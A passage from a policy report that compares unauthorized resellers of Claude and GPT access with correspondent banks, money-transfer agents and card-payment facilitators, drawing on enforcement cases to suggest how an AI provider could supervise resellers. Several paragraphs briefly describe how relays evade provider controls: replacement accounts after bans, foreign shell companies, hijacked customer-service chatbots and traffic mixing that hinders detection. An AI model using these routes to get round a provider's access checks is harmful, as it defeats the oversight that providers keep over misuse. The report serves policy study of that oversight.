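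Price did not predict accuracy across the 24 combinations, and one relay that charged the full official price for GPT-5 still failed the check. The tests included no Claude models, so their failure rate can't be applied to the relays that sell Claude.

### Why bans may leave the chain intact

Anthropic acknowledges that when it bans one of a relay network's accounts, another takes its place. Qian says this happens because hardly anyone runs the whole chain. A relay may lose some accounts to a ban, or even go out of business, but the suppliers still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. According to Qian, a replacement can be running within hours.

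Prices are consistent with this. If bans had made accounts scarce, relays should have charged more, but the ten cheapest relays Lenhard reports all offered discounts above 94% in June. This evidence is weak, because a relay can also keep prices low by supplying a worse model or selling its customers' conversations.

Bans still interrupt service and impose costs. Four of the 17 relays in the CISPA study had closed by the time the paper was finished, though the study did not establish why. 华尔街见闻 reported that small operators were leaving the business, but attributed this to a price war.

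Stricter identity checks could even bring relays more customers. Qian argues that each new check creates a market for people who can get around it. This is plausible, but there is no comparison of relay sales before and after Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026. A 90% discount would attract customers even if Anthropic asked only for an email address.

FATF has a similar worry that de-risking may push payments into less regulated channels, where authorities find them harder to trace. An AI provider that refused to deal with small resellers could likewise push customers to relays, where they would no longer have even a reliable user code.

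### Can disclosed resale compete?

A provider could allow more resale if resellers disclose it, as correspondent banks allow nesting if it is disclosed. Authorized resellers could offer the right model, stable service and a contract the customer could enforce. They could also give the provider a separate code for each user and answer the provider's questions.

Authorized resellers could not match a price that depends on stolen cards, but they might still cost some customers less overall. Relays that keep switching accounts lose the discounts providers give for repeated text, so their customers may use up more credit on the same work. Some people also use relays because they need very little. 华尔街见闻 describes users who would rather spend a few yuan on occasional requests than about 140 yuan a month on a ChatGPT subscription. An authorized reseller could sell these users small prepaid packages.

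Disclosed resale would not help people whom the provider refuses to serve. Anthropic excludes China for national security reasons, so an authorized reseller would have to turn away the customers of most of the relays in these studies. The alternative for that part of the market is enforcement, and Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers.

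Providers would still have to look for hidden resale. IANS reported that some resellers set up companies abroad to sign business agreements with Anthropic or AWS, so convincing company documents aren't enough. Other relays use companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, according to Willison (2026). A wrapper's operator can supply a relay this way without knowing it, and would honestly answer that it has no sub-resellers.

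Traffic can reveal connections between accounts that a questionnaire misses. Anthropic linked some of the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek by their shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. But MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that relays mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse harder to detect.

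A reseller also needs a reason to disclose its distributors. If disclosure leads to months of review, or the provider uses the information to take the distributors' customers, the reseller will be tempted to hide its distributors. A provider could instead approve low-risk distributors quickly, promise not to use their customer information for sales, and reserve suspension for resellers that conceal distributors.

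## When have banks been penalized for the customers of the banks they serve?

Regulators have fined several correspondent banks after criminals, or people under sanctions, reached them through another bank's account. The banks were mainly at fault for their own failures to review the other bank, monitor its payments or act on warnings. Victims of terrorism have also sued banks, but they have to prove much more than a regulator does.

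### HSBC and its Mexican affiliate

Drug traffickers deposited cash at HSBC's Mexican branches in boxes built to fit the teller windows. The money then reached the United States through HSBC Mexico's sales of banknotes to its sister company, HSBC Bank USA, and through wire transfers that brokers sent via HSBC Mexico's correspondent account there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), at least $881 million in drug money went through HSBC Bank USA undetected.

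HSBC Bank USA had a formal policy of doing no due diligence on other companies in the HSBC group, although US law makes no exception for them. It also put Mexico in the lowest of its four risk categories, so its software skipped more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Only four employees reviewed the 13,000 to 15,000 alerts that the software produced each month. By the time of the settlement, about 430 people were doing that job.

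HSBC's parent company knew about the problems in Mexico. In February 2008, officials told HSBC Mexico's chief executive that Mexican police had a recording of a drug lord recommending the bank for laundering money. The chief executive passed the officials' concerns to the head of the HSBC group, but nobody explained them to HSBC Bank USA. When the US bank's top compliance officer found out in 2010 and asked why, the group's head of compliance replied that HSBC doesn't "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another".

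Ignorance did not excuse HSBC Bank USA, because the law required it to carry out due diligence on its foreign correspondent accounts. The bank admitted willfully failing to do this and willfully failing to run an effective anti-money-laundering program. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) lists a third breach, the failure to detect and report suspicious transactions.

HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps to the terms. The agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice also covered sanctions violations, so the sum isn't a penalty for the Mexican account alone.

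### Habib Bank's New York branch

Habib Bank, the largest bank in Pakistan, held an account for Al Rajhi Bank of Saudi Arabia. According to WealthBriefing, New York's financial regulator concluded that Al Rajhi was using the account to make payments for its own affiliates in Malaysia, Jordan and elsewhere. An affiliate's payment could therefore pass through Al Rajhi and then Habib's New York branch into the US financial system. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Al Rajhi accounted for about 24% of the branch's transactions from 2014.

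Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to Pay $225M Fine and Close Its New York Branch* (2017), a law firm's summary of the settlement, explains that Al Rajhi had reported links to Al Qaeda. Habib processed billions of dollars for it without adequate controls and without thoroughly comparing the account's activity with what it had expected. According to Dawn, Habib responded that it had handled only money sent home by Pakistanis working in Saudi Arabia. That would be an innocent explanation, but a bank would ordinarily support it with the comparison that Habib had not done thoroughly.

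The regulator also found faults unrelated to Al Rajhi. Habib kept a "good guy" list of supposedly low-risk customers whose payments it didn't screen. At least $250 million went through unscreened because of the list, including transactions by an identified terrorist and an international arms dealer. Habib agreed to pay $225 million and close the branch.

One allegation, that Habib had no information about Al Rajhi's customers, worried Clifford Chance because FATF had told banks a year earlier that they didn't need to carry out due diligence on a respondent's customers. The two positions are compatible if the regulator meant that Habib should have known what kinds of customers Al Rajhi served. But a cautious bank could easily read the settlement as requiring a file on each customer, and might decide to drop its riskier respondents instead.

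### Deutsche Bank, FBME and Danske Estonia

Unlike HSBC Bank USA, which hadn't looked at its respondent, Deutsche Bank examined two of its respondents closely, recorded what was wrong and kept both accounts for years. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020) gives the details.

Deutsche Bank handled more than $618 billion in dollar payments for FBME, a bank registered in Tanzania and run mainly from Cyprus. In 2007, Deutsche asked about one of FBME's customers, an offshore company. FBME replied that it had identified the owner but could not share the information under Cypriot law. Three years later, Deutsche flagged another payment by the same company and noted that it had asked before, but kept FBME as a client. The US government later determined that the owner was a Russian businessman affiliated with a Syrian weapons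 research facility.

Danske Estonia was a branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Many of the branch's customers lived outside Estonia, particularly in Russia and other former Soviet states, and sent dollars through its account at Deutsche. Deutsche scored its clients' risk from one to ten, and gave Danske Estonia an eight in 2007, a nine in 2009 and a ten in 2010.

In April 2011, Deutsche warned Danske Estonia that it might close its account. In November 2013, a compliance director visited the branch and wrote in a draft memo that there was a "basis for closure", but apparently never sent it. Two weeks later, the director argued for keeping the account while reducing the risks. Deutsche agreed, partly because the branch was important to its worldwide relationship with Danske. Deutsche closed the account in October 2015, after clearing more than $267 billion.

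Over those eight years, Deutsche identified 340 suspicious transactions connected with the account, or about one in every 4,800. That rate doesn't prove much without a comparison with similar banks. The stronger evidence is that Deutsche's own staff kept asking for improvements and recording that they hadn't happened. Fortune (2020) reported that JPMorgan, by contrast, cut off the Estonian branch in 2013 because so many of its customers were based abroad.

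New York found that Deutsche had operated unsafely and lacked an effective anti-money-laundering program. Among other failings, its policies didn't specify what pattern of risk scores or suspicious activity should lead it to close a correspondent account. The $150 million penalty also covered Deutsche's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Federal Reserve (2023) fined Deutsche a further $186 million, partly for making too little progress under earlier orders.

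### When the respondent lies

Danske Bank pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy to commit bank fraud for misleading its US correspondent banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. The US banks had required information about the customers and controls of Danske's Estonian branch before they would open or maintain accounts. By February 2014 at the latest, Danske knew from audits, regulators and a whistleblower that some customers' transactions were highly suspicious and that the branch's controls were inadequate, but it lied to the US banks about both.

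Danske Bank's Estonian branch moved $160 billion through US banks for its nonresident customers. Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million that it was paying to other authorities.

The correspondents in this case were victims of the respondent's fraud, but a correspondent can be a victim and still be at fault. Deutsche had given Danske Estonia its worst possible risk score more than three years before February 2014, so it had good reason to doubt the branch's assurances.

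### Westpac and the disclosed nested banks

Nine of the foreign banks that held accounts at Westpac, a large Australian bank, told it that they let other banks use their services. Correspondents ask for this kind of disclosure. But according to the *Statement of agreed facts and admissions* (2020), which Westpac and AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator, submitted to the court, Westpac's files showed no assessment of how likely or how serious the resulting risk was. A flaw in Westpac's scoring model also let staff record these nested banks without affecting the foreign bank's overall rating.

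Westpac's reviews also left out some correspondent accounts, because the bank identified such accounts by the computer system they were on rather than by what the foreign banks used them for, and so missed those on other systems.

In *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Westpac*, the judge, Beach (2020), found that Westpac hadn't meant to break the law and had reasonably believed it was complying. An outside reviewer had approved its process in 2012, and the regulator, AUSTRAC, had examined it in 2016 without identifying a breach. The judge still considered Westpac's 96 breaches serious. They came from 48 inadequate risk assessments and 48 inadequate due diligence assessments.

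Westpac paid A$1.3 billion for six groups of breaches, including more than 19 million late reports of international transfers. The amount is therefore weak evidence of what a court would impose for poor correspondent reviews alone.

### Other warnings the banks had

The banks had other warnings too.

| Bank | Warning | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC Bank USA | A Japanese respondent kept sending it numbered sequences of traveler's checks, bought in Russia and signed in the same illegible scrawl | Cleared them without suitable monitoring until late 2008; they totaled more than $290 million |
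| HSBC Bank USA | More than 4,000 alerts were waiting for review | Lowered a country's risk rating and cleared the alerts |
| Habib | Regulators had ordered it to fix its controls in 2006 and again in 2015 | Still had severe weaknesses in 2016, when examiners found 855 alerts that staff had cleared without review |
| Deutsche (FBME) | Other banks had linked FBME to money laundering by Russian organized crime | Kept the account, partly because Cyprus's central bank praised FBME's controls |
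| Deutsche (Danske Estonia) | The branch promised in 2008 to move away from nonresident customers, but its business with them grew | Offered training, raised the risk score and kept the account |
| Westpac | AUSTRAC recommended seven improvements to its correspondent reviews in 2016 | Took steps that didn't adequately address them |

In several of these cases, staff had noticed the problem, but the bank then failed to pay for more reviewers or give up a profitable client.

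### Fault without a proven crime

The authorities could penalize these correspondents without proving that the banks had joined in money laundering. HSBC's offense under the anti-money-laundering law was its failure to run a proper program and check its respondents. The $881 million was a measure of the harm that failure had allowed, but HSBC would have had the same duty even if no trafficker had used the account. Westpac's 96 breaches likewise concerned the quality of its assessments rather than particular criminal payments.

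New York's financial regulator came closest to holding a bank responsible for other people's conduct. In its order against Deutsche Bank, it warned that a bank may be liable if it keeps a client "despite repeated indications of facilitation of improper transactions". Even then, the bank is at fault for keeping the account. The regulator didn't find that Deutsche knew at the time who many of the customers of FBME, a bank it served, really were.

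Proving that a bank took part in a crime is harder. German prosecutors also investigated Deutsche Bank's role in the Danske affair but closed the case for lack of evidence, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). They still fined the bank €13.5 million for filing suspicious activity reports late, which was again the bank's own failure.

HSBC and Habib were also accused of misconduct that was more active and more serious than a badly completed risk assessment. HSBC affiliates removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages, and Habib let a customer leave out the name of a person barred from the US financial system. These acts helped prohibited payments get through.

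### Section 311

The US government can also act against the foreign bank directly. Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can find that a foreign bank, a country, a type of account or a class of transactions is of "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury needs reasonable grounds, not a criminal conviction. FinCEN, which exercises this power, can then impose any of five special measures. Four make US banks keep records or collect information, such as who owns or uses an account. The fifth forbids or restricts correspondent accounts for the foreign bank.

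A foreign bank can lose its accounts before any ban takes effect. FinCEN announced its finding against FBME on July 15, 2014, and proposed a ban. Within three days, Deutsche Bank decided to end the relationship, which it had kept for years despite the evidence in its own files. FBME's court challenge delayed the ban until 2017, but FBME had lost Deutsche Bank, its most important correspondent, long before then.

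FinCEN used section 311 again in October 2025, against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate. It accused Huione of laundering at least $4 billion, including the proceeds of North Korean hacking and online investment scams. US banks may not hold correspondent accounts for Huione. They must also take reasonable steps to keep its transactions out of the accounts they hold for other foreign banks, since Huione could otherwise regain access as a nested customer.

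Section 311 therefore gives correspondents a public decision that a particular intermediary is too dangerous to serve. AI providers have no equivalent. But Section 311 is a poor substitute for a correspondent's own judgment, because FinCEN names few institutions, and it named FBME only after Deutsche had handled hundreds of billions of dollars for that bank.

### What victims have to prove

People injured in terrorist attacks, and the families of those killed, can sue under the US Anti-Terrorism Act. Since 2016, they have been able to sue anyone who aided and abetted an attack by a designated terrorist organization. The plaintiffs must show that:

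- the organization committed a wrongful act that injured them;
- the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity when it gave its help;
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

The leading case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), concerns social media companies. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who misused them. To be liable, a defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong and helped it succeed. The Court left open whether a company could be liable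 if it provided routine services in an unusual way or gave especially extensive help.

*Kaplan v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2021) shows what unusual treatment can look like in banking. People injured by Hezbollah rockets in 2006 alleged that the bank knowingly served customers belonging to Hezbollah and exempted them from its normal rules on large cash deposits. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed because news reports and Hezbollah's own statements had publicly connected those customers to the group. The court decided only whether the allegations would be enough if true, and it ruled before *Taamneh*.

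The defendant in *Kaplan* was the respondent bank, which dealt directly with the alleged Hezbollah customers. Correspondent banks are a step removed from such customers and harder to sue. In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), victims of the same rocket campaign also sued American Express Bank, the Lebanese bank's correspondent in New York, for negligence. The appeals court rejected that claim because New York law doesn't require a bank to protect strangers from deliberate wrongs by its customers.

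*Siegel v. HSBC North America Holdings* (2019) concerned Al Rajhi, the Saudi bank also involved in Habib's case. Victims of the 2005 hotel bombings in Amman, Jordan, argued that HSBC had helped the attackers by providing Al Rajhi with dollar services despite its alleged links to terrorism. They lost because they hadn't plausibly alleged that HSBC knew it was playing a role in the violence, or that money from HSBC had reached the attackers. HSBC had also stopped dealing with Al Rajhi ten months before the bombings.

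New York could penalize Habib for failing to understand and monitor its Al Rajhi account, and didn't have to connect the account to any attack. The victims in Amman had suffered terrible harm but couldn't link it to HSBC.

The two kinds of liability also create different incentives. A bank that worries only about victims' suits might prefer to know little about its respondents, because awareness is part of what a plaintiff must prove. A bank with a regulatory duty can't protect itself this way, as the HSBC Bank USA case shows.

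### Warnings from an AI reseller

Suppose the company that sells the coding assistant built on Claude warns Anthropic in March that one of its distributors has stopped checking new users. In April, the company reports that 40 of that distributor's users have tried to write malware. In June, Anthropic's software flags more requests under the distributor's code. The distributor is still selling access in September, when the first warning is with the partnerships team, the second is in a support queue and the third is with the safety team.

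No bank regulator could fine Anthropic for this. A victim of the malware would probably also struggle to prove aiding and abetting if Anthropic had merely failed to cut off a customer. The case would be stronger if Anthropic had given the distributor special treatment, such as exempting it from the usual safety filters after the warnings. Negligence claims follow different rules, which vary by state, and the three warnings could be important evidence that Anthropic should have foreseen the harm.

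Anthropic could avoid the banks' mistakes without waiting for a law. HSBC's experience suggests keeping all warnings about a reseller in one file, whichever team or cloud platform received them. Westpac's suggests that a disclosure should lead to action. If a reseller reports that its distributor no longer checks users, the distributor's risk rating should rise automatically, and somebody should have to decide within a few days whether to restrict the distributor's access.

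Deutsche's case is the most useful, because better detection wouldn't have solved the problem. Anthropic should decide in advance what will make it suspend a distributor, for example a second serious warning before the first has been resolved. Any exception should require written reasons and a review date. Without a date, a company can keep an account open for years on a promise to improve, as Deutsche did with Danske Estonia.

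Anthropic should also avoid punishing the company for its March report. It could restrict the distributor's code and leave the coding assistant's other users alone.

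## When does a money transmitter answer for its agents?

Money transmitters such as Western Union and MoneyGram send cash for people who may not have a bank account. They sell much of this service through agents, which are shops they don't own. US law requires the companies to supervise these agents. The authorities have penalized both companies for continuing to use agents that their own staff had identified as probably helping fraudsters.

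### A shop that acts in the company's name

Suppose a woman in Ohio goes to a convenience store with a Western Union sign to send $300 to her son in Lima, Peru. She hands over the cash and a fee, and gets a ten-digit reference number. Her son takes the number to a pharmacy, which pays him within minutes. Western Union owns neither shop but pays both a commission.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) with Western Union describes a network of about 550,000 agent locations. Every transfer goes through Western Union's computer system, and the company can usually refuse a transfer or cancel it before anyone collects the money. It can also suspend or terminate any location. In some countries it works through master agents, larger businesses that sign up the individual locations. Its contract with the largest master agent, FEXCO, still let Western Union cut off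 any location it considered a legal, financial or reputational risk.

The store in Ohio sells Western Union's service to Western Union's customers, but a respondent bank acts for itself. The Ugandan bank sells its own services under its own name, and the New York bank can't decide which branches the Ugandan bank opens.

### Recommendation 14 and the US rules

FATF's Recommendation 14 requires countries to license or register money transmitters and supervise them. A country can either license or register each agent too, or require the company to keep a current list of agents for the authorities. In either case, the company must include its agents in its anti-money-laundering program and monitor whether they follow it. Better Regulation's *General Glossary*, which reproduces FATF's definitions, defines an agent as someone who provides the service on the company's behalf, "whether by contract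 with or under the direction of" the company. A contract is therefore enough to make the rule apply, even if the company gives the agent few instructions.

In the United States, a money transmitter, called the principal, must register with FinCEN and keep a list of its agents. A shop that only acts as an agent doesn't have to register. Each year the principal must update the list with details such as each agent's address, its services and the months in which it handled more than $100,000 for the principal. FinCEN and law enforcement can ask to see the list.

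Both the principal and the agent must also have an anti-money-laundering program with written controls, a responsible person, staff training and independent review. Their contract can say who writes the policies, but under FinCEN's *Guidance on Existing AML Program Rule Compliance Obligations for MSB Principals* (2016), neither can avoid liability by pointing to that contract. The principal must at least:

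- identify the owners of its agents;
- evaluate the agents' operations continually and watch for changes;
- evaluate how well the agents carry out their policies and controls.

FinCEN adds that the principal should have procedures for dealing with agents that don't comply, including ending their contracts.

### One $4,500 transfer

In February 2006, a fraudster told a 60-year-old man in Pennsylvania that he would receive a $1 million prize if he first paid legal fees. The man sent $4,500 through Western Union, and a shop in London paid it out the next day, but he never received a prize.

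Other fraudsters posed as relatives in trouble, advertised goods they didn't have or offered fake jobs. Some shops helped them in return for a share of the money. Their staff entered false addresses and ID details, which concealed who had collected the payment. The person checking the ID was part of the fraud, so a stricter ID rule would not have stopped it. The companies had to look for patterns across many transfers instead.

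They had the data to do this from victims' complaints. Western Union recorded which location had paid out each reported transfer and regularly listed the locations with the most complaints.

### A few shops with most of the complaints

In 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department analyzed 49 Canadian outlets that accounted for about 58% of the reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

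The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, alleged a similar pattern in two other cases. In a post about its case against Western Union, the FTC said that the company had 17,710 locations in Mexico in 2012, and that 137 of them accounted for more than 80% of the reported fraud. In a court filing against MoneyGram, the FTC (2018) calculated that 3.71% of agents worldwide had received five or more complaints since 2013, and that these agents accounted for about 84% of all complaints. MoneyGram neither admitted nor denied the allegations in that filing.

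These figures show that the companies could have started with a small number of locations. Busy shops attract more complaints even if they are honest, so some of the shops on the lists may have been honest.

Western Union's defense was that fraud made up less than a tenth of 1% of consumer transfers (Schectman and Bartz, 2017, *Western Union admits to aiding wire fraud, to pay $586 million*). That could be true of the whole network even if a few shops were paying out a great deal of stolen money.

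### Why the shops stayed open

In 2004, a Western Union security employee proposed a rule that would in effect have suspended any location with 15 fraud complaints in 120 days, but the company didn't adopt it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the rule could have led Western Union to suspend or terminate more than 2,000 locations and could have prevented over $174 million in reported losses.

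Two London shops would have been among them. Western Union's security staff flagged both in November 2005, three months before one of them paid out the Pennsylvania man's $4,500. Western Union bought the rest of FEXCO's money transfer business in 2009, knowing these shops had some of the largest fraud payouts in its network. It then had a direct contract with each shop, but it still didn't act on its staff's recommendation to suspend them.

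Compliance staff again recommended suspending or terminating both shops in April 2010, and a UK employee noted that losing them would mean "a huge financial loss". For about three weeks, Western Union stopped the shops from paying out transfers from the United States. In June, an analyst found that one of them had paid out more reported fraud that year than any other Western Union agent in the world. When a compliance officer recommended terminating the other, a senior sales executive replied, "Let's be careful here." Western Union terminated that shop in October 2012, almost seven years after the first warning, but the shop the analyst had identified was still an agent in January 2017.

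Western Union also got around a suspension rule it had accepted. In 2011, it told the FTC that it would immediately suspend any British agent if reported fraud reached 5% of the agent's payouts in a month. It then barred certain British agents from paying out transfers from the United States. Because Americans had made most of the complaints, these agents would no longer reach 5%, but they could still pay out money stolen from people in other countries.

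MoneyGram's sales department had similar influence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Moneygram International Inc. Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Wire Fraud Violations* describes an April 2007 meeting at which the fraud department recommended closing 32 Canadian agents it called "the worst of the worst". The sales department objected, and the agents stayed open. Reported fraud in the United States and Canada rose from 1,575 cases in 2004 to 19,614 in 2008.

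Sales staff had a reason to object. A 2008 proposal at Western Union warned that their pay often depended on the agents' performance. If the fraud department succeeded, the company would make fewer transfers.

Terminating agents did not fully solve the fraud problem either. After Western Union terminated many British agents in early 2010, its compliance staff found that fraud had moved to other shops in the same areas. The company needed to keep watching those areas.

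### Penalties and required changes

Western Union and MoneyGram each signed a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted to aiding and abetting wire fraud and willfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Western Union Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Consumer Fraud Violations* and *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement* describe the later settlements, which also resolved FTC claims.

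| Settlement | Payment | Main changes required |
|---|---|---|
| MoneyGram, 2012 | $100 million | An outside monitor for five years; US standards for agents everywhere; no bonus for executives who fail their compliance duties |
| Western Union, 2017 | $586 million | Discipline for high-risk agents; blocks on people named in fraud reports; refunds when the company breaks its own anti-fraud procedures |
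| MoneyGram, 2018 | $125 million | Government ID for every sender and recipient; blocks within two days of a complaint; discipline for agents linked to reported fraudsters |

Neither company was automatically liable for every dishonest shop. Western Union accepted responsibility for "certain conduct of its Agents", but the charges concerned its own poor program and its decision to keep working with shops it had reason to think were corrupt. The case differs from *Taamneh*, in which the social media companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, because Western Union's staff had identified particular suspect shops and the company kept paying them commissions. Both companies settled, so no court had to decide whether such conduct amounted to aiding and abetting.

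### Thomas Haider

Thomas Haider was MoneyGram's chief compliance officer from 2003 to 2008 and oversaw its fraud and anti-money-laundering departments. He had the final authority to terminate agents, but after the sales department objected, he didn't terminate most of the 49 Canadian outlets. Four of them had drawn 150 fraud reports in six months, and the man who ran them later admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud.

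Haider also organized the work so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally didn't receive the fraud department's totals for each outlet. As a result, MoneyGram often failed to report the outlets it knew had the most complaints.

In December 2014, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally and sued to enforce it. In *Treasury v Haider* (2016), he argued that the duty to have an anti-money-laundering program applies to companies, not to individuals. The court refused to dismiss the case because a separate provision allows penalties against a "partner, director, officer, or employee" for willful violations, as WilmerHale's *AML Litigation and Individual Liability* (2016) explains. Haider settled in May 2017. He paid $250,000, admitted the failures and accepted a three-year ban on compliance work at any money transmitter.

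The case probably strengthens compliance officers in disputes with sales staff, because the officers can point out that they might have to pay a penalty themselves. It could also deter good candidates from the job, especially at companies where sales staff usually win those disputes. Haider is a poor example of an officer without power, because he could have closed the outlets himself.

### What happened after the reforms

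The first MoneyGram settlements didn't solve the problem. Complaints rose from about 26,485 in 2012 to 75,628 in 2016, even though the company had been under an FTC order since 2009 and the Justice Department agreement since 2012.

The 2009 order required MoneyGram to investigate any location that received two complaints in 30 days, or whose complaints reached 5% of the transfers it paid out in a month. If MoneyGram missed the investigation deadline, it had to suspend the location. But according to the FTC, MoneyGram's 2013 internal guidelines called for suspension only when fraud exceeded 75% of a location's transactions. The company was also more lenient with large chains. It suspended no locations of the chain with the most complaints until about May 2017, even though fraud exceeded 50% of transfers at some of them.

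Complaints fell significantly in 2017, after MoneyGram began to discipline agents more seriously, including the large chains. This is the best evidence that discipline works, but some of the improvement may have come from repairing MoneyGram's software for blocking suspicious transfers, which had malfunctioned from April 2015 to October 2016. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because most victims never complain to the company.

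Victims got some money back. FindKnowDo's *FTC and DOJ Order MoneyGram to Pay $115 Million in Refunds* reported that nearly 40,000 people would share the $115 million. The 2017 Western Union documents describe the promised reforms but are too early to show their results.

### Resellers that sell under an AI provider's name

Suppose Anthropic authorizes a distributor in Brazil to sell Claude under Anthropic's name and terms. Anthropic sets the price, approves the sign-up questions and can close any account. The distributor recruits 200 local computer shops, and four of them bring in most of the customers whom Anthropic later bans for fraud.

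This distributor is much more like a Western Union agent than a respondent bank. Anthropic can use each of its powers to prevent harm. Because it controls price, it can pay for customer checks and stop rewarding shops for volume alone. It also controls sign-up, so it can require an ID before an account opens, and it can use its power to terminate to remove the four shops. The more of these powers Anthropic holds, the harder it is to justify leaving all the responsibility to the distributor. GitHub Copilot is a weaker case, because GitHub sells its own product under its own name and decides who may use it.

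Anthropic would need to record which shop brought in each customer to see the pattern. It should also measure misuse as a share of each shop's customers, so that a large shop doesn't look bad just because of its size. MoneyGram's 2009 order suggests a useful rule for delays. If Anthropic hasn't finished reviewing a shop by a fixed date, the shop should lose the right to sign up new customers until the review is done. Sales staff would then have a reason to want the review finished.

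Anthropic would get less help from victims than the money transmitters did. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent transfer has a receipt with a reference number, but someone who receives a convincing scam email usually can't tell whether an AI wrote it, let alone which reseller sold the subscription. Anthropic would have to rely mainly on its own monitoring, and would have less evidence where it can't see the prompts.

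### Could liability discourage control?

If responsibility depends on control, a provider might give up some control to limit its responsibility. It could sell access wholesale, let resellers set their own prices and terms, and avoid collecting data about them. Users could then be worse off than under a provider that supervised its resellers imperfectly.

The money transmitter cases don't test this argument well, because Western Union already had nearly all the control it needed. MoneyGram's contracts with large chains, however, typically let it suspend money transfers at a location but not terminate the location. The FTC doesn't explain why, but the chains may have had the bargaining power to refuse a termination clause.

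FinCEN's rules partly address the objection, since a principal has to monitor its agents however loose its contracts are. A principal could still stop using agents and deal with independent companies. But an independent US money transmitter has to register and run its own program, and FinCEN's guidance in the Federal Register (2004) covers the risks from foreign counterparties as well as foreign agents. An independent AI reseller usually has no such duties, so a provider that gave up control could leave nobody responsible for checking customers.

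A rule for AI could prevent this by setting a minimum level of control over every authorized reseller, whatever name it sells under. For example, the provider might have to keep the right to terminate any seller and to see misuse figures for each one. A provider that signed a contract without those rights, as MoneyGram did with its chains, would be breaking the rule.

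## How do card networks control merchants they have no contract with?

Visa and Mastercard don't sign contracts with most of the merchants that take their cards. They control the merchants through banks, which must pass the networks' rules down the chain and pay when a merchant cheats. An AI provider could use similar rules for its resellers, but it would lack the card networks' main source of evidence, cardholder complaints.

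### From the network to a market stall

A potter selling at a market might take cards through a phone app. The company behind the app is a payment facilitator, which signs up small sellers, called sub-merchants, and passes on the money from their card sales. The facilitator has a contract with an acquirer, a bank that collects card payments for sellers, and the acquirer holds a license from the card network.

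Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024) explains that the facilitator can sign the potter up on the acquirer's behalf. Mastercard doesn't sign that contract, but it dictates much of it through its current rulebook (2026). The potter must agree to follow Mastercard's rules and accept that Mastercard can enforce them and can ban the potter from using the Mastercard brand at any time, for any reason.

If a customer pays $60 for a mug that never arrives, the bank that issued the card can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The acquirer has to cover the $60. It normally recovers the money from the facilitator, which tries to recover it from the potter. If the potter has disappeared, the facilitator takes the loss, and if the facilitator is bankrupt, the acquirer does. Mastercard holds the acquirer responsible for "all acts and omissions" of both the facilitator and the potter. A facilitator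 can protect itself by holding back some of each seller's money as a reserve.

This works partly because the acquirer can afford to pay. Visa required acquirers that use facilitators in the United States and Canada to have at least $100 million in equity, according to the consultancy RPY Innovations' *Visa Card Brand Rules Update to Payment Facilitation*.

### Registering and checking

An acquirer must register each facilitator with Mastercard and wait for written confirmation before using it. Mastercard can refuse or decline to renew the registration, and can charge an acquirer up to $25,000 for every 30 days that the acquirer breaks these rules. Visa also requires registration.

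The acquirer can have the facilitator verify that each sub-merchant is a real business, keep the records and watch for fraud. The acquirer must be able to get the records immediately on request, and it remains fully responsible if the facilitator does the work badly. This is closer to agency than to reliance, because the facilitator acts for the acquirer and applies the network's standards.

The two networks differ on whether to deal with facilitators directly. Until August 2026, Visa required each facilitator in Central Europe, the Middle East and Africa to get certified and sign an agreement with it. Mastercard (2025) can require a signed agreement from any facilitator it considers important enough. The facilitator and its acquirers then share liability for the facilitator's breaches. If the facilitator hasn't signed after 30 days, Mastercard tells the acquirers to stop using it within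 another 180 days.

Both networks forbid one facilitator to work under another. They are stricter than FATF, which accepts nested banks if the respondent discloses them. But the ban doesn't remove every hidden layer. RPY Innovations reported that Visa let facilitators serve online marketplaces, which have many sellers of their own. Visa required the acquirer to sign the marketplace's contract, however much the marketplace sold, and at least 75% of the sellers to be in the marketplace's country.

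### Risky trades and large sellers

Mastercard bans illegal sales and sales that could damage its brand. It allows some legal but risky trades, such as gambling and adult content, under closer control. The acquirer must register each seller in these trades before accepting its payments, even if a facilitator signed it up. The facilitator also needs Mastercard's specific approval to serve these sellers. Mastercard (2026) set the registration fee at $1,000 per seller per year and added a $50,000 annual license fee for acquirers of high-risk merchants.

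A seller that grows large enough also needs a contract directly with the acquirer. In 2024, Visa set the threshold at $1 million in annual Visa sales. The facilitator could keep processing the seller's payments, so it didn't have to lose a large customer to the acquirer.

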